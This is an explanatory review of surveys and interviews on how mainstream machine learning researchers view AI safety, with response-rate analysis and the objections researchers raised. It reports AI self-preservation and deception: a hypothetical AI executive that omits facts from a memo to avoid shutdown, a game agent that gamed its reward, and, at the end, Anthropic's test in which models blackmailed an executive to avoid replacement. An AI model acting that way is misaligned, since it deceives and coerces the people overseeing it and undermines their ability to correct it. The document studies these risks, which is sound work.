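# How receptive mainstream machine learning researchers are to AI safety: evidence from surveys and interviews

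## What would it mean for ML researchers to be receptive to AI safety?

AI safety is research whose main purpose is to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, rather than to make them more capable. Almost all current AI is based on machine learning (ML), in which a program learns patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules. The people best equipped to do safety research are therefore mostly ML researchers, but most ML researchers work on something else. Since 2016, several groups have used surveys and interviews to learn what they think of AI safety. The groups did not all ask about the same thing, and most of the fieldwork predates the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

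### Safety, alignment and AGI

The longest-used definition of AI safety research comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts and its collaborators carried out in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the 2023 wording, which covers any AI-related research that aims primarily at "minimizing potential risks of AI systems", beyond the reduction in risk that comes from better capabilities anyway. Ordinary work on the accuracy of a medical classifier, for example, would not count, even though a more accurate classifier makes fewer dangerous mistakes.

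The definition came with a broad set of examples, including making ML algorithms easier for humans to interpret for the sake of safety, policy research on the public benefits of AI, and research on long-term existential risks, meaning threats to the survival of humanity or its future. In 2023, some respondents also saw an example about measuring and reducing bias in AI models. A respondent who wants more AI safety research may therefore be thinking of extinction or of unfair hiring software. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, used a different definition in their 2019 survey, so it is risky to compare their percentages with ESPAI's.

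The phrase "AI safety" also has connotations that defining it doesn't remove. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a University College London survey, criticises AI safety for putting existential and speculative risks ahead of immediate ones that affect people unequally. A researcher who agrees might dislike the label but still approve of much that the ESPAI definition covers.

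AI alignment is the part of AI safety that deals with getting AI systems to pursue what their designers or users intend. Gates (2022), then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford who had just finished interviewing ML researchers, illustrated it in a talk with a program that played a boat-racing video game. The designers wanted the program to win races, but the reward they specified was for points. The program found a corner of the course where it could circle indefinitely and collect bonus items, which earned more points than racing did.

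Discussions of alignment are usually about future artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work. Gates described it to interviewees as AI that could serve as a chief executive or a scientist. The ESPAI questions refer to "high-level machine intelligence", which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, settled on systems that do science, engineering and mathematics research better than the best human scientists. A respondent could reasonably expect AI to reach one of these thresholds decades before another.

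### Who counts as mainstream

ML researchers publish much of their main work at peer-reviewed conferences, so surveyors can get names from the lists of authors. Most of the studies started from two conferences, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The 2023 ESPAI added three more conferences and a journal. O'Donovan and colleagues instead drew authors from four AI-related categories of the preprint server arXiv, partly to reach people in companies and the public sector. This also brought in scientists from other fields who apply AI, and social scientists who study it.

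"Mainstream" researchers here are people who have recently published ordinary AI research and were not chosen for their opinions about risk. They need not be senior (38 of the 97 people Gates interviewed were PhD students) or represent all of AI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first ESPAI, raises the concern that NeurIPS and ICML authors represent machine learning better than they represent AI as a whole.

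Two of the samples include people from outside the mainstream. Gates interviewed 92 people from the conferences and five others chosen individually, whom *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* describes as having thought about alignment "uncommonly much". Field wrote mostly to NeurIPS authors, but also to about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the fellows of a safety programme in Cambridge.

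### Two arguments and an AI chief executive

When the studies cover the argument for worrying about advanced AI, and not just AI safety in general, they usually focus on two claims. Gates presented both to interviewees using one hypothetical scenario.

The alignment problem argument is that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Suppose a company appoints an AI as its chief executive, and the owner tells it to maximise profit, try not to exploit people, not run out of money and avoid side effects. A human manager would understand much that these instructions leave unstated. Engineers have to turn all of it into a mathematical objective that the system can optimise, and they do not know how to do that well for human values and intentions. The AI then pursues the objective it has been given, even where that differs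 from what the owner meant.

Now suppose the AI notices that some of its plans fail because people shut it down. It needs approval from people who want a one-page memo, and it can leave out whatever would make them refuse. The AI avoids being shut down because it can't earn a profit while it is off, even though nobody gave it an instinct for survival. The instrumental incentives argument is that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to make sure nobody shuts them off or limits them in pursuing their goals, and that this is also dangerous.

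The general idea behind the memo is instrumental convergence, a thesis of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Some intermediate goals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different purposes would tend to adopt them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. He points out that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," so even this robot would have a reason to preserve itself.

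The alignment problem and instrumental incentives arguments are stronger together. Engineers routinely fix badly specified objectives by trial and error, as they did with the boat, so the alignment problem argument alone invites the reply that they can do the same with future systems. But according to the instrumental incentives argument, a capable system with a slightly wrong objective would have a reason to resist correction, and on Gates's account people might then get only one attempt. The key question is whether future systems will plan ahead and pursue goals in this way, or whether designers can build them so that they do not.

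How to interpret the answers depends on how the questions were worded. Both of Gates's questions combined a prediction with a judgement ("and this is dangerous"), so someone who expected imperfect optimisation but no great harm from it could reasonably reject the argument. Grace and colleagues report that ESPAI respondents read a summary of Russell's version of the alignment problem, in which an advanced AI follows a request literally but misses what the person wanted, and were then asked whether it pointed to an important problem. A respondent could say yes without believing the conclusion.

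### Why these opinions matter

Alignment research developed partly outside universities. Much of the early discussion took place on web forums such as LessWrong and in independent institutes such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Gates's talk appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. By June 2022, when Gates surveyed the field, it also included teams at the AI companies DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and academics at Berkeley, Stanford, New York University and Cambridge.

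Field-building means deliberately bringing more researchers, money and institutions into AI safety. People still disagree about whether it should aim to make AI safety an ordinary academic field within ML. Supporters point out that far more people work on making AI capable than on making it safe, and that most of the skill, students and peer reviewers are in mainstream ML. They argue that if AI safety stays on forums and in a few institutes, it will not catch up and will miss criticism that would improve it.

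Opponents of expanding the field fear that it would lose its focus as it grew. Academic ML rewards problems with clear benchmarks and quick publications, while alignment researchers still don't agree on which questions to study, so newcomers might relabel their existing work as safety. Some of that work would be useful for present-day systems but have little bearing on much more advanced ones.

How to recruit ML researchers into AI safety depends on what they think of the arguments for it. If they reject the arguments, recruiters would have to change their minds or appeal to them on other grounds. If they have never heard the arguments, recruiters would mostly have to explain them. If they accept the arguments but still don't move into the field, the obstacle is career concerns, funding or not having a problem they know how to start on.

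### Five senses of receptiveness

"Receptive" can mean at least five things:

- wanting more safety research, by whoever does it
- knowing the ideas, or at least having heard the terms
- accepting the arguments
- being willing to work on safety oneself
- acting, for instance by starting a project or changing what one teaches

Marta, a hypothetical assistant professor, works on computer vision. In a survey, she ticks "more" when asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, thinking of interpretability and medical scanners. She has never heard of instrumental convergence. When an interviewer explains the example of the AI chief executive, she finds the part about the badly specified objective obviously right and the part about the memo far-fetched. She would not work on the problem herself, because she has four students to get through their degrees and would not know what experiment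 to run first. Six months later, she has added a slide on misspecified objectives to her lecture course.

Marta can accurately be described as a supporter of AI safety in one study, ignorant of it in another, half persuaded in a third, and unavailable as a recruit. A colleague of hers could just as easily show the reverse pattern. He might spend every working day making image classifiers robust to tampering, which many people would call safety research, and still regard talk of AI resisting shutdown as science fiction.

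Views on how fast AI should advance are also a separate matter. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a survey that covered slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. A person can favour a slowdown without wanting to do safety research, or be keen on safety research because they think it lets development continue.

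### Who answers, and who does not

The response rate is the share of invited people who answered a survey. A low rate is common, and it isn't a problem if the people who answer resemble those who don't. Non-response bias is the error that arises when the two groups differ in the opinions being studied.

A hypothetical survey shows how large nonresponse bias can be. Surveyors invite 1,000 researchers, exactly half of whom want more safety research. Those who want it find the topic interesting, so 20% of them reply, compared with 10% of the rest. The surveyors get 150 replies, a 15% response rate, and 100 of those replies come from people who want more safety research. Support is therefore two thirds among respondents, although it is one half among all the researchers invited. Inviting 20,000 researchers would bring in 3,000 replies and make the estimate more precise, but it would still be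 about two thirds.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes two researchers who did not answer the 2023 ESPAI. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions because he thought many were written from the perspective of people who fear catastrophe. If many sceptics did the same, the results overstate researchers' concern. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she generally does not answer strangers who ask her to do extra work. She suspects that such surveys attract people who get less email and are more eager to be heard, and that these people tend to be junior. It is harder to say in which direction that would bias the results.

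Surveyors can try to reduce non-response bias and check for it. The ESPAI teams kept their invitations vague about the subject, and in 2023 they offered $50 after a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate substantially. Gates's first email did not mention risks from advanced AI. Researchers can also compare respondents with non-respondents. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which draws on the same 2019 survey as Zhang and colleagues, found that respondents had lower h-indexes (a measure of how much a researcher publishes and is cited) than non-respondents and were more likely to work in universities. That fits Mitchell's guess, though the paper found no worrying level of bias overall. Such checks only compare publicly available traits, so they cannot show whether non-respondents hold different opinions.

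The response rate also depends on how people are counted. The 524 responses to the 2019 survey are 20% of the 2,652 people contacted according to one paper, and 17% of about 3,030 according to the other. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6%, which matches the number of people who started their questionnaire, but the 4,260 responses they analysed amount to 4.3% of those invited.

No study in the table below measures all five senses of receptiveness. Field's dates are approximate, based on the release of one of the texts that respondents read (June 2024) and of the results (February 2025).

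| Study | Fieldwork | Population | Respondents | Senses measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* | 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 352 | Wanting more; accepting the arguments |
| Zhang and colleagues | September–October 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 524 | Wanting more; knowing the ideas |
| Gates, interviews | February–March 2022, follow-up 5–6 months later | 92 researchers from NeurIPS and ICML, 5 hand-picked | 97 | Knowing; accepting; willingness; acting |
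| ESPAI 2022 | Summer 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | About 700 | Wanting more; accepting the arguments |
| ESPAI 2023, Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 2,778 | Wanting more; accepting the arguments |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | Authors of AI papers on arXiv | 4,260 | None directly; worries about AI |
| Field | Between June 2024 and February 2025 | Mostly NeurIPS authors, some PhD students and safety researchers | 111 | Knowing; accepting |

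## Do ML researchers want more AI safety research, and has that changed?

Most ML researchers who answer surveys want more AI safety research. In the ESPAI surveys, the share of respondents who thought society should prioritize it more rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in summer 2022 and 70% in October 2023. However, the question was broad, and only a minority of the researchers invited took part.

### What ESPAI asked

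Respondents first read the broad definition of AI safety research from the previous section. Its examples included existential risk, interpretability, formal verification (mathematically proving that a system meets its specification), and policy research on the public benefits of AI. They then answered the question "How much should society prioritize AI safety research", compared with how much it does now.

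The percentages below come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The numbers of respondents come from Grace and colleagues.

| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much less | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Less | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| About the same | 38% | 20% | 22% |
| More | 35% | 35% | 36% |
| Much more | 14% | 33% | 34% |
| *More or much more* | *49%* | *69%* | *70%* |
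| People answering | 167 | 263 | 1,329 |

The share answering "much more" grew, matched mostly by a fall in "about the same", while the share answering "more" barely changed. Few respondents wanted less safety research in any of the three years.

The policy example makes the definition especially broad, since research on the public benefits of AI doesn't have to be about risk. In 2023, Grace and colleagues added the extra example about bias to the original wording for a random half of respondents. The two groups' answers didn't differ significantly (p = 0.56), so the team combined them. Mentioning bias therefore doesn't seem to increase support. But both groups saw the policy and interpretability examples, so the experiment can't show how many people would want more research on existential risk alone.

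Respondents also give up nothing by answering "more". The question is about what society should do, and it leaves out what society would have to give up.

Publications differ slightly on the 2016 result. The text of *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives 48%, but the percentages in its table add up to 47%, which is probably where Zhang and colleagues got the 47% they cite. AI Impacts later gave 49% without explaining the change. Two percentage points is only three or four of the 167 people, though, and Grace and colleagues mention that better data cleaning slightly shifted another ESPAI result. For 2022, the journal paper gives 68% and AI Impacts gives 69%, which looks like rounding.

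### When support rose

Support rose by 19 or 20 percentage points between 2016 and 2022, which is too large a difference to be sampling error. With samples of 167 and 263, the margin of error on the difference is about 9 points. Between 2022 and 2023 the difference was only 1 or 2 points, with a margin of about 6, so support may not have changed.

This timing is surprising because about the same share of ML researchers wanted more safety research after OpenAI released ChatGPT as before. The 2022 survey closed on 3 August, almost four months before the release. Over the following year, many people signed two open letters on AI risk, and governments took their first serious interest in regulating AI. Researchers' forecast for when high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing also moved from 2060 to 2047.

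The rise may have come well before 2022. Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers in autumn 2019 and found that 68% wanted AI safety to have a higher priority. If that figure is comparable with ESPAI's, nearly all of the change happened within about three years of the first ESPAI. But AI Impacts warns that much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues reworded so many questions.

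It is also unclear whether individual researchers changed their minds. The 2016 survey went to 1,634 authors from the 2015 conferences. The 2022 survey went to about 4,271, roughly half of the authors from 2021, so the pool had grown about fivefold. Most of the people eligible in 2022 could not have been in the 2016 survey, and newcomers to the field may have arrived with different views. AI Impacts invited everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey to take part again, to compare the same people over time, but its summary of the 2022 results doesn't report their answers separately.

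The 2023 survey changed the pool of respondents again by adding four publication venues. Grace and colleagues report that researchers from the new venues had similar opinions to NeurIPS and ICML authors, but the detailed comparison they publish covers forecasts and not the safety question.

The question may hide some of the growth in support, because respondents compare the priority they want with the current one, and safety research expanded over these years. A researcher who wanted a fixed amount of safety research, and who noticed the expansion, would have moved from "more" towards "about the same". A steady 70% could therefore mean that researchers wanted a larger total effort in 2023 than in 2022.

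### A narrower question about alignment

ESPAI also asked about one specific risk. Respondents read a summary by Stuart Russell that combined arguments about the alignment problem and instrumental incentives. They then rated how important the problem was and, compared with other problems in AI, how valuable it was to work on today and how hard it was.

| Opinion of Russell's problem | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
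|---|---|---|---|
| At least moderately important | 70% | 82% | 86% |
| Very important, or among the most important in the field | 39% | 58% | 54% |
| At least as valuable to work on today as other problems | 36% | 60% | 70% |
| More valuable to work on today than other problems | 8% | 27% | 31% |
| Harder than other problems | 33% | 57% | 57% |

In 2016, most respondents thought the problem was important but not yet a good use of time, and 63% thought it less valuable to work on than other problems in the field. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* was therefore generous in describing the results as broad support for "the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments". By 2023, the share who thought the problem less valuable to work on had fallen to 30%.

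Answers about the value of alignment research are stronger evidence of a change in attitude than answers to the priority question, because respondents had to compare alignment with other problems in AI, which for most of them would include their own. Still, fewer than a third in 2023 thought alignment was more valuable to work on than other problems. The most common answer was "as valuable", and a researcher who believes that has no particular reason to switch to alignment.

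Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents calling the problem at least moderately important rose, but the share putting it among the most important problems in the field fell from 21% to 13%.

Many of the same researchers attributed public fears about AI to misunderstandings of AI research. In 2023, 55% said that people's concerns about future risks were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to such misunderstandings, compared with 59% in 2022. When AI Impacts asked in 2016 what the misunderstandings were, 74 people described some. The most common complaint, from 13 of them, was that people underestimate how far away AGI is at the current rate of progress. Another 11 objected to the idea that AI will control humans or come into conflict with them, which is close to what the instrumental incentives argument implies.

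### What worries researchers most

The University College London survey seems to point the other way. In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 answers into categories, assigning each answer to up to three. Only 3% of researchers named existential risk, and 4% named alignment and control. The largest categories were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers see AI as a fairly normal technology and worry mainly about how people use it.

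The two surveys are compatible. The ESPAI question is about one topic that the surveyors chose, and respondents can want more AI safety research without ranking it first. The London question allows only one answer, so it doesn't record anyone's second-greatest worry. Existential risk is the greatest worry for 3% of respondents, but there is no way to tell how many of the others take it seriously.

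Some of the other worries would also count as reasons for safety research under ESPAI's definition. In the London survey, for example, about 4% named the "black box" problem, that nobody can see why a model produces the output it does. Interpretability research tries to address this problem.

ESPAI's results show a similar ranking on a 2023 question about how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came top, with 86% of respondents calling for substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion with 79%. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals came seventh when Grace and colleagues ordered the scenarios by extreme concern. Even so, more than 30% of respondents called for substantial or extreme concern about each scenario.

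The figures are higher still for direct questions about extinction. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of ESPAI respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. A researcher can believe that and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to questions like these. They argue that ESPAI treats researchers as experts with privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for the probability of extinction conceals how uncertain and divided researchers are. They also point out that the organisation that runs ESPAI focuses on existential risk.

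The objection is strongest against the forecasts. Grace and colleagues themselves caution that experts' predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth, and the answers in their survey depended on how the question was asked. Respondents who were asked in how many years high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing gave a combined answer of 17 years. Others were given fixed dates and asked for probabilities, and their answers implied 34 years. Grace and colleagues defend the survey by arguing that researchers' familiarity with the technology still makes their guesses among the better ones available. They also publish the full spread of answers, which shows plenty of disagreement.

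This criticism applies less to the priority question, which is about what society should do rather than what will happen. Respondents could also express other concerns through the eleven scenarios, and 115 people added one of their own. But many of the survey's questions are about superhuman AI, which may well make respondents more inclined to favour safety research. A weakness of the London survey is that it had no question on whether there should be more safety research.

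### Would the people who didn't answer agree?

In 2023, AI Impacts invited 18,459 researchers with working email addresses to take its survey, and 2,778 (15%) responded. Of those respondents, 70% wanted more safety research, so support among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 10.5%, if no non-respondents agreed, to 95.5%, if all of them did.

Neither extreme is likely, so it helps to ask how different the non-respondents would have to be for the majority to disappear. Call the share of non-respondents who want more safety research *x*. Support among everyone invited is then

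0.15 × 70% + 0.85 × *x*

This is below 50% only if *x* is below about 46%, which means support would have to be at least 24 percentage points lower among nonrespondents than among respondents. If the whole population were evenly split, supporters would have to be 2.3 times as likely to respond as everyone else (21% against 9%) to produce the survey's result. That bias would be large, but not absurd for a survey on a subject that some people find fascinating and others find silly.

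The surveyors checked whether respondents differed from non-respondents. In 2016, they compared 406 respondents with 399 non-respondents. The respondents had fewer citations on average (about 2,700 against 4,500) and had spent less time in the field (8.6 years against 11.1). In 2023, researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and the share of respondents working in industry was 61% of the share among non-respondents.

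These differences would distort the results only if the under-represented groups held different opinions, and they mostly did not on the risk of extremely bad outcomes. In 2023, 58% of all respondents gave such outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 56% of those with more than 10,000 citations. The figure was lower, at 48%, among people with at least twenty years in their current field. Grace and colleagues did not publish the same comparison for the safety question.

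They also checked whether the survey had attracted enthusiasts. Only 10% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and they take this as evidence that few respondents had an ideological stake in the subject. But 1,113 of the 2,778 respondents had thought about it either "a lot" or "a great deal", and people who had thought more tended to give human extinction a higher probability (a median of 9% against 5%). If such people were more likely to respond, the survey overstates concern.

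The invitations were deliberately vague but included links to earlier ESPAI surveys, so recipients could find out what the questions would be like. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it. In 2023, 95% of respondents finished the survey, compared with only 73% in 2022.

Most ML researchers therefore probably want more safety research, but this is not certain, and the exact share is unknown. The evidence that support has grown is stronger, because a response bias that stayed the same from survey to survey could not produce a rise. For response bias to explain the whole increase between 2016 and 2022, supporters' chance of responding, relative to everyone else's, would need to have more than doubled.

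Non-response is at least as serious a problem for the London survey, which offered no payment. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people, and 3,718 (3.7%) answered the question about their greatest worry. Their sample is the larger of the two, but it is a smaller share of the people invited.

### Since 2023

The most recent ESPAI figure is from October 2023. Katja Grace, who leads the series, wrote in July 2025 that results from a 2024 survey would be out soon, but the journal paper she and her colleagues published in October 2025 reports results only up to 2023.

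Other surveys give only indirect evidence. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. In a survey by Bao and colleagues (2025), 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI. Both results are consistent with continued support for safety research, but neither survey included ESPAI's question, so they can't show whether support has changed.

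In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to make it possible to deliberately slow automated AI development. The letter suggests that concern is common enough inside the industry for many people to express it publicly. But the signatories chose themselves rather than being sampled, and nobody knows how many of their colleagues disagreed. The letter is also about the pace of AI development, on which ML researchers were much more divided in 2023 than on safety research. 35% of ESPAI respondents said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would.

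## What did researchers say when the arguments were put to them in person?

When Vael Gates explained the two arguments to ML researchers individually in early 2022, somewhat more than half accepted each of them at some point in the conversation. Far fewer were interested in working on alignment, and about one in seven later reported doing something new at work because of the interview. The interviews took place more than eight months before ChatGPT was released, so most participants were responding to arguments about systems unlike any they had seen.

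### How Gates ran the interviews

*Interviews*, the study's website, describes the 92 participants from NeurIPS and ICML as a random selection from the 2021 submissions. Gates emailed researchers without an introduction, paid those who agreed to take part, and talked to each for 40 to 60 minutes in February or March.

The invitation described a study of how AI researchers see AI and the future of their field. It gave two sample questions, one about the largest benefits and risks of AI and one about how recipients would change their colleagues' views. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the people from the conferences responded, which tilted the sample towards "friendly, sociable people who wanted to talk about their work". The invitation didn't mention AI safety, so few of them can have responded out of an interest in it, but friendly people may be more willing to agree with an interviewer.

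Of the 97 participants, 66 worked only in universities and 21 only in industry. PhD students were by far the largest group, followed by ten assistant professors. The median age was about 30, and 87 participants were men.

Gates usually began with broad questions about AI and the world in 50 years, then described the progress from early deep learning to GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and asked whether AI would ever be able to do all current human jobs. At some point in the conversation, 73 people said it would. Of these, 32% expected it within 50 years and 40% in 50 to 200 years. After that question, Gates introduced the AI chief executive and asked about the alignment problem and instrumental incentives.

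Not everyone got the same questions. In *Interview with David Duvenaud*, conducted on 2 February, Gates asked the University of Toronto professor about his motivation, his colleagues and AI safety as a field, but put neither argument to him. Duvenaud had already spent several hundred hours on AI safety research.

### From hearing the terms to acting

Maheen Shermohammed analysed the transcripts with help from Gates, and they published the results in February 2023. The number of people with a recorded answer varies a lot between questions.

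| Result | Share | People with an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard of AI safety | 76% | 96 |
| Had heard of AI alignment | 41% | 96 |
| Called the alignment problem argument valid | 58% (55 people) | 95 |
| Called the instrumental incentives argument valid | 60% (55 people) | 91 |
| Potentially interested in alignment research | 24% (13 people) | 55 |
| Already doing alignment research | 5% (3 people) | 55 |
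| Reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, 5–6 months later | 51% (42 people) | 82 |
| Reported a new action at work, 5–6 months later | 15% (12 people) | 82 |

More than half of the researchers who accepted the alignment problem argument (30 of 55) had never heard of AI alignment.

The way Shermohammed and Gates counted responses makes acceptance look higher than it otherwise might. They counted anyone who called an argument valid at any point as accepting it, even if that person also rejected it. 58 people called the alignment problem argument invalid at some point, more than called it valid, so at least 18 said both. If anyone who ever called the argument invalid had instead counted as rejecting it, at most 37 of the 95 (39%) would have accepted it. For the instrumental incentives argument, the figure would be at most 40 of 91 (44%). Researchers are best described as divided, with many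 of them ambivalent.

Gates was also not a neutral interviewer. When one participant asked what the study was for, Gates said, "I'm part of the AI alignment community," and Gates's June 2022 talk argued that AI poses an existential risk. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates compared the conversations to therapy, "which is also about changing beliefs and behaviors", and thought that being friendly and well informed had helped. A less sympathetic interviewer might have found fewer researchers who accepted the arguments.

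Gates tended not to ask participants about working on alignment if they rejected the arguments or thought AGI would never happen, because the question might frustrate them. The 24% who were potentially interested are therefore 24% of a fairly receptive group. They are 13% of all 97 participants. If Gates had asked everyone, the share expressing interest would probably have been between 13% and 24%.

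Accepting the alignment problem argument made surprisingly little difference to researchers' willingness to work on alignment. Among people with answers to both questions, 12 of the 37 who accepted the argument were interested in alignment research or already doing it, compared with 4 of the 13 who rejected it. Those 13 were presumably the sceptics who seemed most engaged, so the comparison probably understates the effect of acceptance.

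Most of the interested researchers said they needed to learn more, or wanted a specific research question or better incentives. Those who weren't interested often felt the problem was not theirs. In *Interview with cvgig*, an anonymous computational neuroscientist agreed completely with the alignment problem argument but said, "I have my own interests and priorities." The neuroscientist would reconsider if their work seemed to contribute to the danger, or if there were strong evidence that very general AI was close.

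### What lasted

On 29 July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the participants, mainly to request permission to publish their transcripts, which the other 11 had already given. Gates also asked whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs and whether it had caused them to take any new actions in their work. Of the 86, 82 replied, so non-response is not a serious problem at this stage.

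Of the 47 respondents who had accepted the alignment problem argument, 45% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, compared with 60% of the other 35, so a lasting effect doesn't necessarily mean that Gates convinced them. Some of the sceptics may have found the discussion interesting without being persuaded, and people who already agreed may have had less to learn. But most of the people who reported a new action, nine of 12, had accepted the argument.

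Oddly, none of the 12 had expressed interest in alignment research. Seven had said they would not work on it, and the other five had no recorded answer. Of the 13 people who had expressed interest, 11 replied to the follow-up, and all 11 said they had taken no new action.

None of the 11 interested people were among the 12 respondents who had taken a new action, which is a good reason not to treat expressions of interest as a forecast of how many people will start alignment research. But the result doesn't show that interest makes people less likely to act. If the 12 actions had fallen at random among the 82 respondents, there would be about a 15% chance that none of the interested people had taken one. The question was also broad. A "new action" could be a project or a change in how someone made decisions, and a person could mention the subject to a colleague without wanting to research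 it. Almost all of the 12 had never heard of AI alignment before, so they may have had more new things to do.

It is also hard to know how much of the reported change the interviews caused. All the effects were self-reported by people who had been willing to talk to Gates, and there was no control group of similar researchers who discussed something else. Some participants might have changed their views anyway over those months. Those who told Gates during the interview that they had changed their mind were much more likely to report a lasting effect later. This consistency makes careless answers less likely, but both answers could still reflect a wish to please rather than the effect of the arguments.

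### The main objections

Some researchers who rejected the argument about the alignment problem expected people to solve it in the normal course of AI development. The neuroscientist thought the field made little effort to understand its systems while progress was fast, but that "once you hit a wall, things come back to interpretability." A reader of Gates's transcripts disagreed, arguing that when research gets stuck, progress usually comes from a side branch that doesn't have the problem, not from people going back to understand the main branch. The neuroscientist also pointed out that companies reward small improvements in performance, which gives researchers little reason to study how their systems work.

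Normal development might even make the problem worse. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes how this could happen through reinforcement learning, which trains systems by rewarding good results. If the training tasks involve influencing the world over a long period, acquiring resources and power may help a system succeed, and training would favour systems that do so. This could happen even if developers were careful. The author had put the chance of this being catastrophic at 20–25%, which is one person's judgement.

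One of the two most common reasons for rejecting the instrumental incentives argument was that nobody would design the objective in a dangerous way. "It's very dependent on the objective function that you select," the neuroscientist told Gates, and it seemed "pretty ridiculous" to tell an AI chief executive to maximise profit instead of people's happiness. Gates replied that getting AI to optimise for human values was, in a sense, the goal of alignment research. Happiness is also harder to specify than profit. The neuroscientist largely conceded this, adding that simple objectives have pathological consequences in large, complex systems. Leaving power-seeking out of the objective also isn't enough to prevent it if training can reward it anyway.

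Other researchers expected testing to reveal problems before a system was used in the real world, which is roughly how engineers make most products safe. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, agrees in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that testing before release can prevent many harms, but argues that it is not sufficient. Developers may use a model internally before they release it, and somebody could steal it once it exists. METR points out that a developer can withdraw a public service but can't remove the risk of theft just by stopping further training. Tests can also miss a problem, especially if the system has a reason to behave well while people are watching.

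Some participants raised the other common objection to the instrumental incentives argument, that humans or other AI systems would keep an advanced AI in check. This objection faces the same difficulty. The AI chief executive in Gates's scenario is already under oversight and evades it with an incomplete memo. Oversight works only if the overseers can find out what the AI has left out. The scenario doesn't show that they would fail, and a second AI checking the memo might well catch the omission if it was itself reliable.

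A more philosophical objection was that humans have alignment problems too. The neuroscientist mentioned companies and governments that are "disenfranchising and abusing people all around the world". The argument was that if societies survive badly aligned people and institutions, they can survive badly aligned AI. Duvenaud shared the worry about institutions but told Gates that "the only thing that saves us is that these governments are incompetent", and that AI would make control easier. On this view, AI misalignment could be worse than human misalignment, because a highly capable AI would lack the incompetence that has limited the damage so far.

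Some participants also argued that alignment need not be perfect. This is surely right for many uses of AI, and Gates suggested to the neuroscientist that frequent human feedback might keep a system doing roughly what people wanted. The disagreement is about whether people could still correct the remaining errors once the system became more capable than them.

Seventeen people said misuse was a bigger problem than misaligned AGI, and 11 thought AGI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks. The neuroscientist worried about surveillance and military targeting, and considered climate change, pandemics and nuclear war "much more likely" causes of social collapse. These are objections to making alignment a priority. Someone can accept both arguments and still believe their time is better spent on something else.

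A few objections were based on the limits of AI at the time. One interviewee doubted that GPT-3 could carry out any plan, since it imitated many writers and had no single stable personality. Readers of Gates's transcripts replied that a short prompt could make it imitate one person consistently, and that developers would make future systems more coherent because incoherence made them less useful.

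### Examples from current systems

Some interviewees who were not interested in alignment research said they would need to see examples of these risks in current systems. In early 2022, Gates had few examples to offer beyond misspecified objectives in games and simulations. The neuroscientist suggested adversarial examples, which are images with tiny alterations that cause a classifier to make absurd mistakes, but Gates thought these were somewhat different from a system that plans against its operators.

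There is better evidence now. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested 16 AI models from several developers in simulated companies, where the models could read and send emails. In one scenario, a model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair to stop the replacement.

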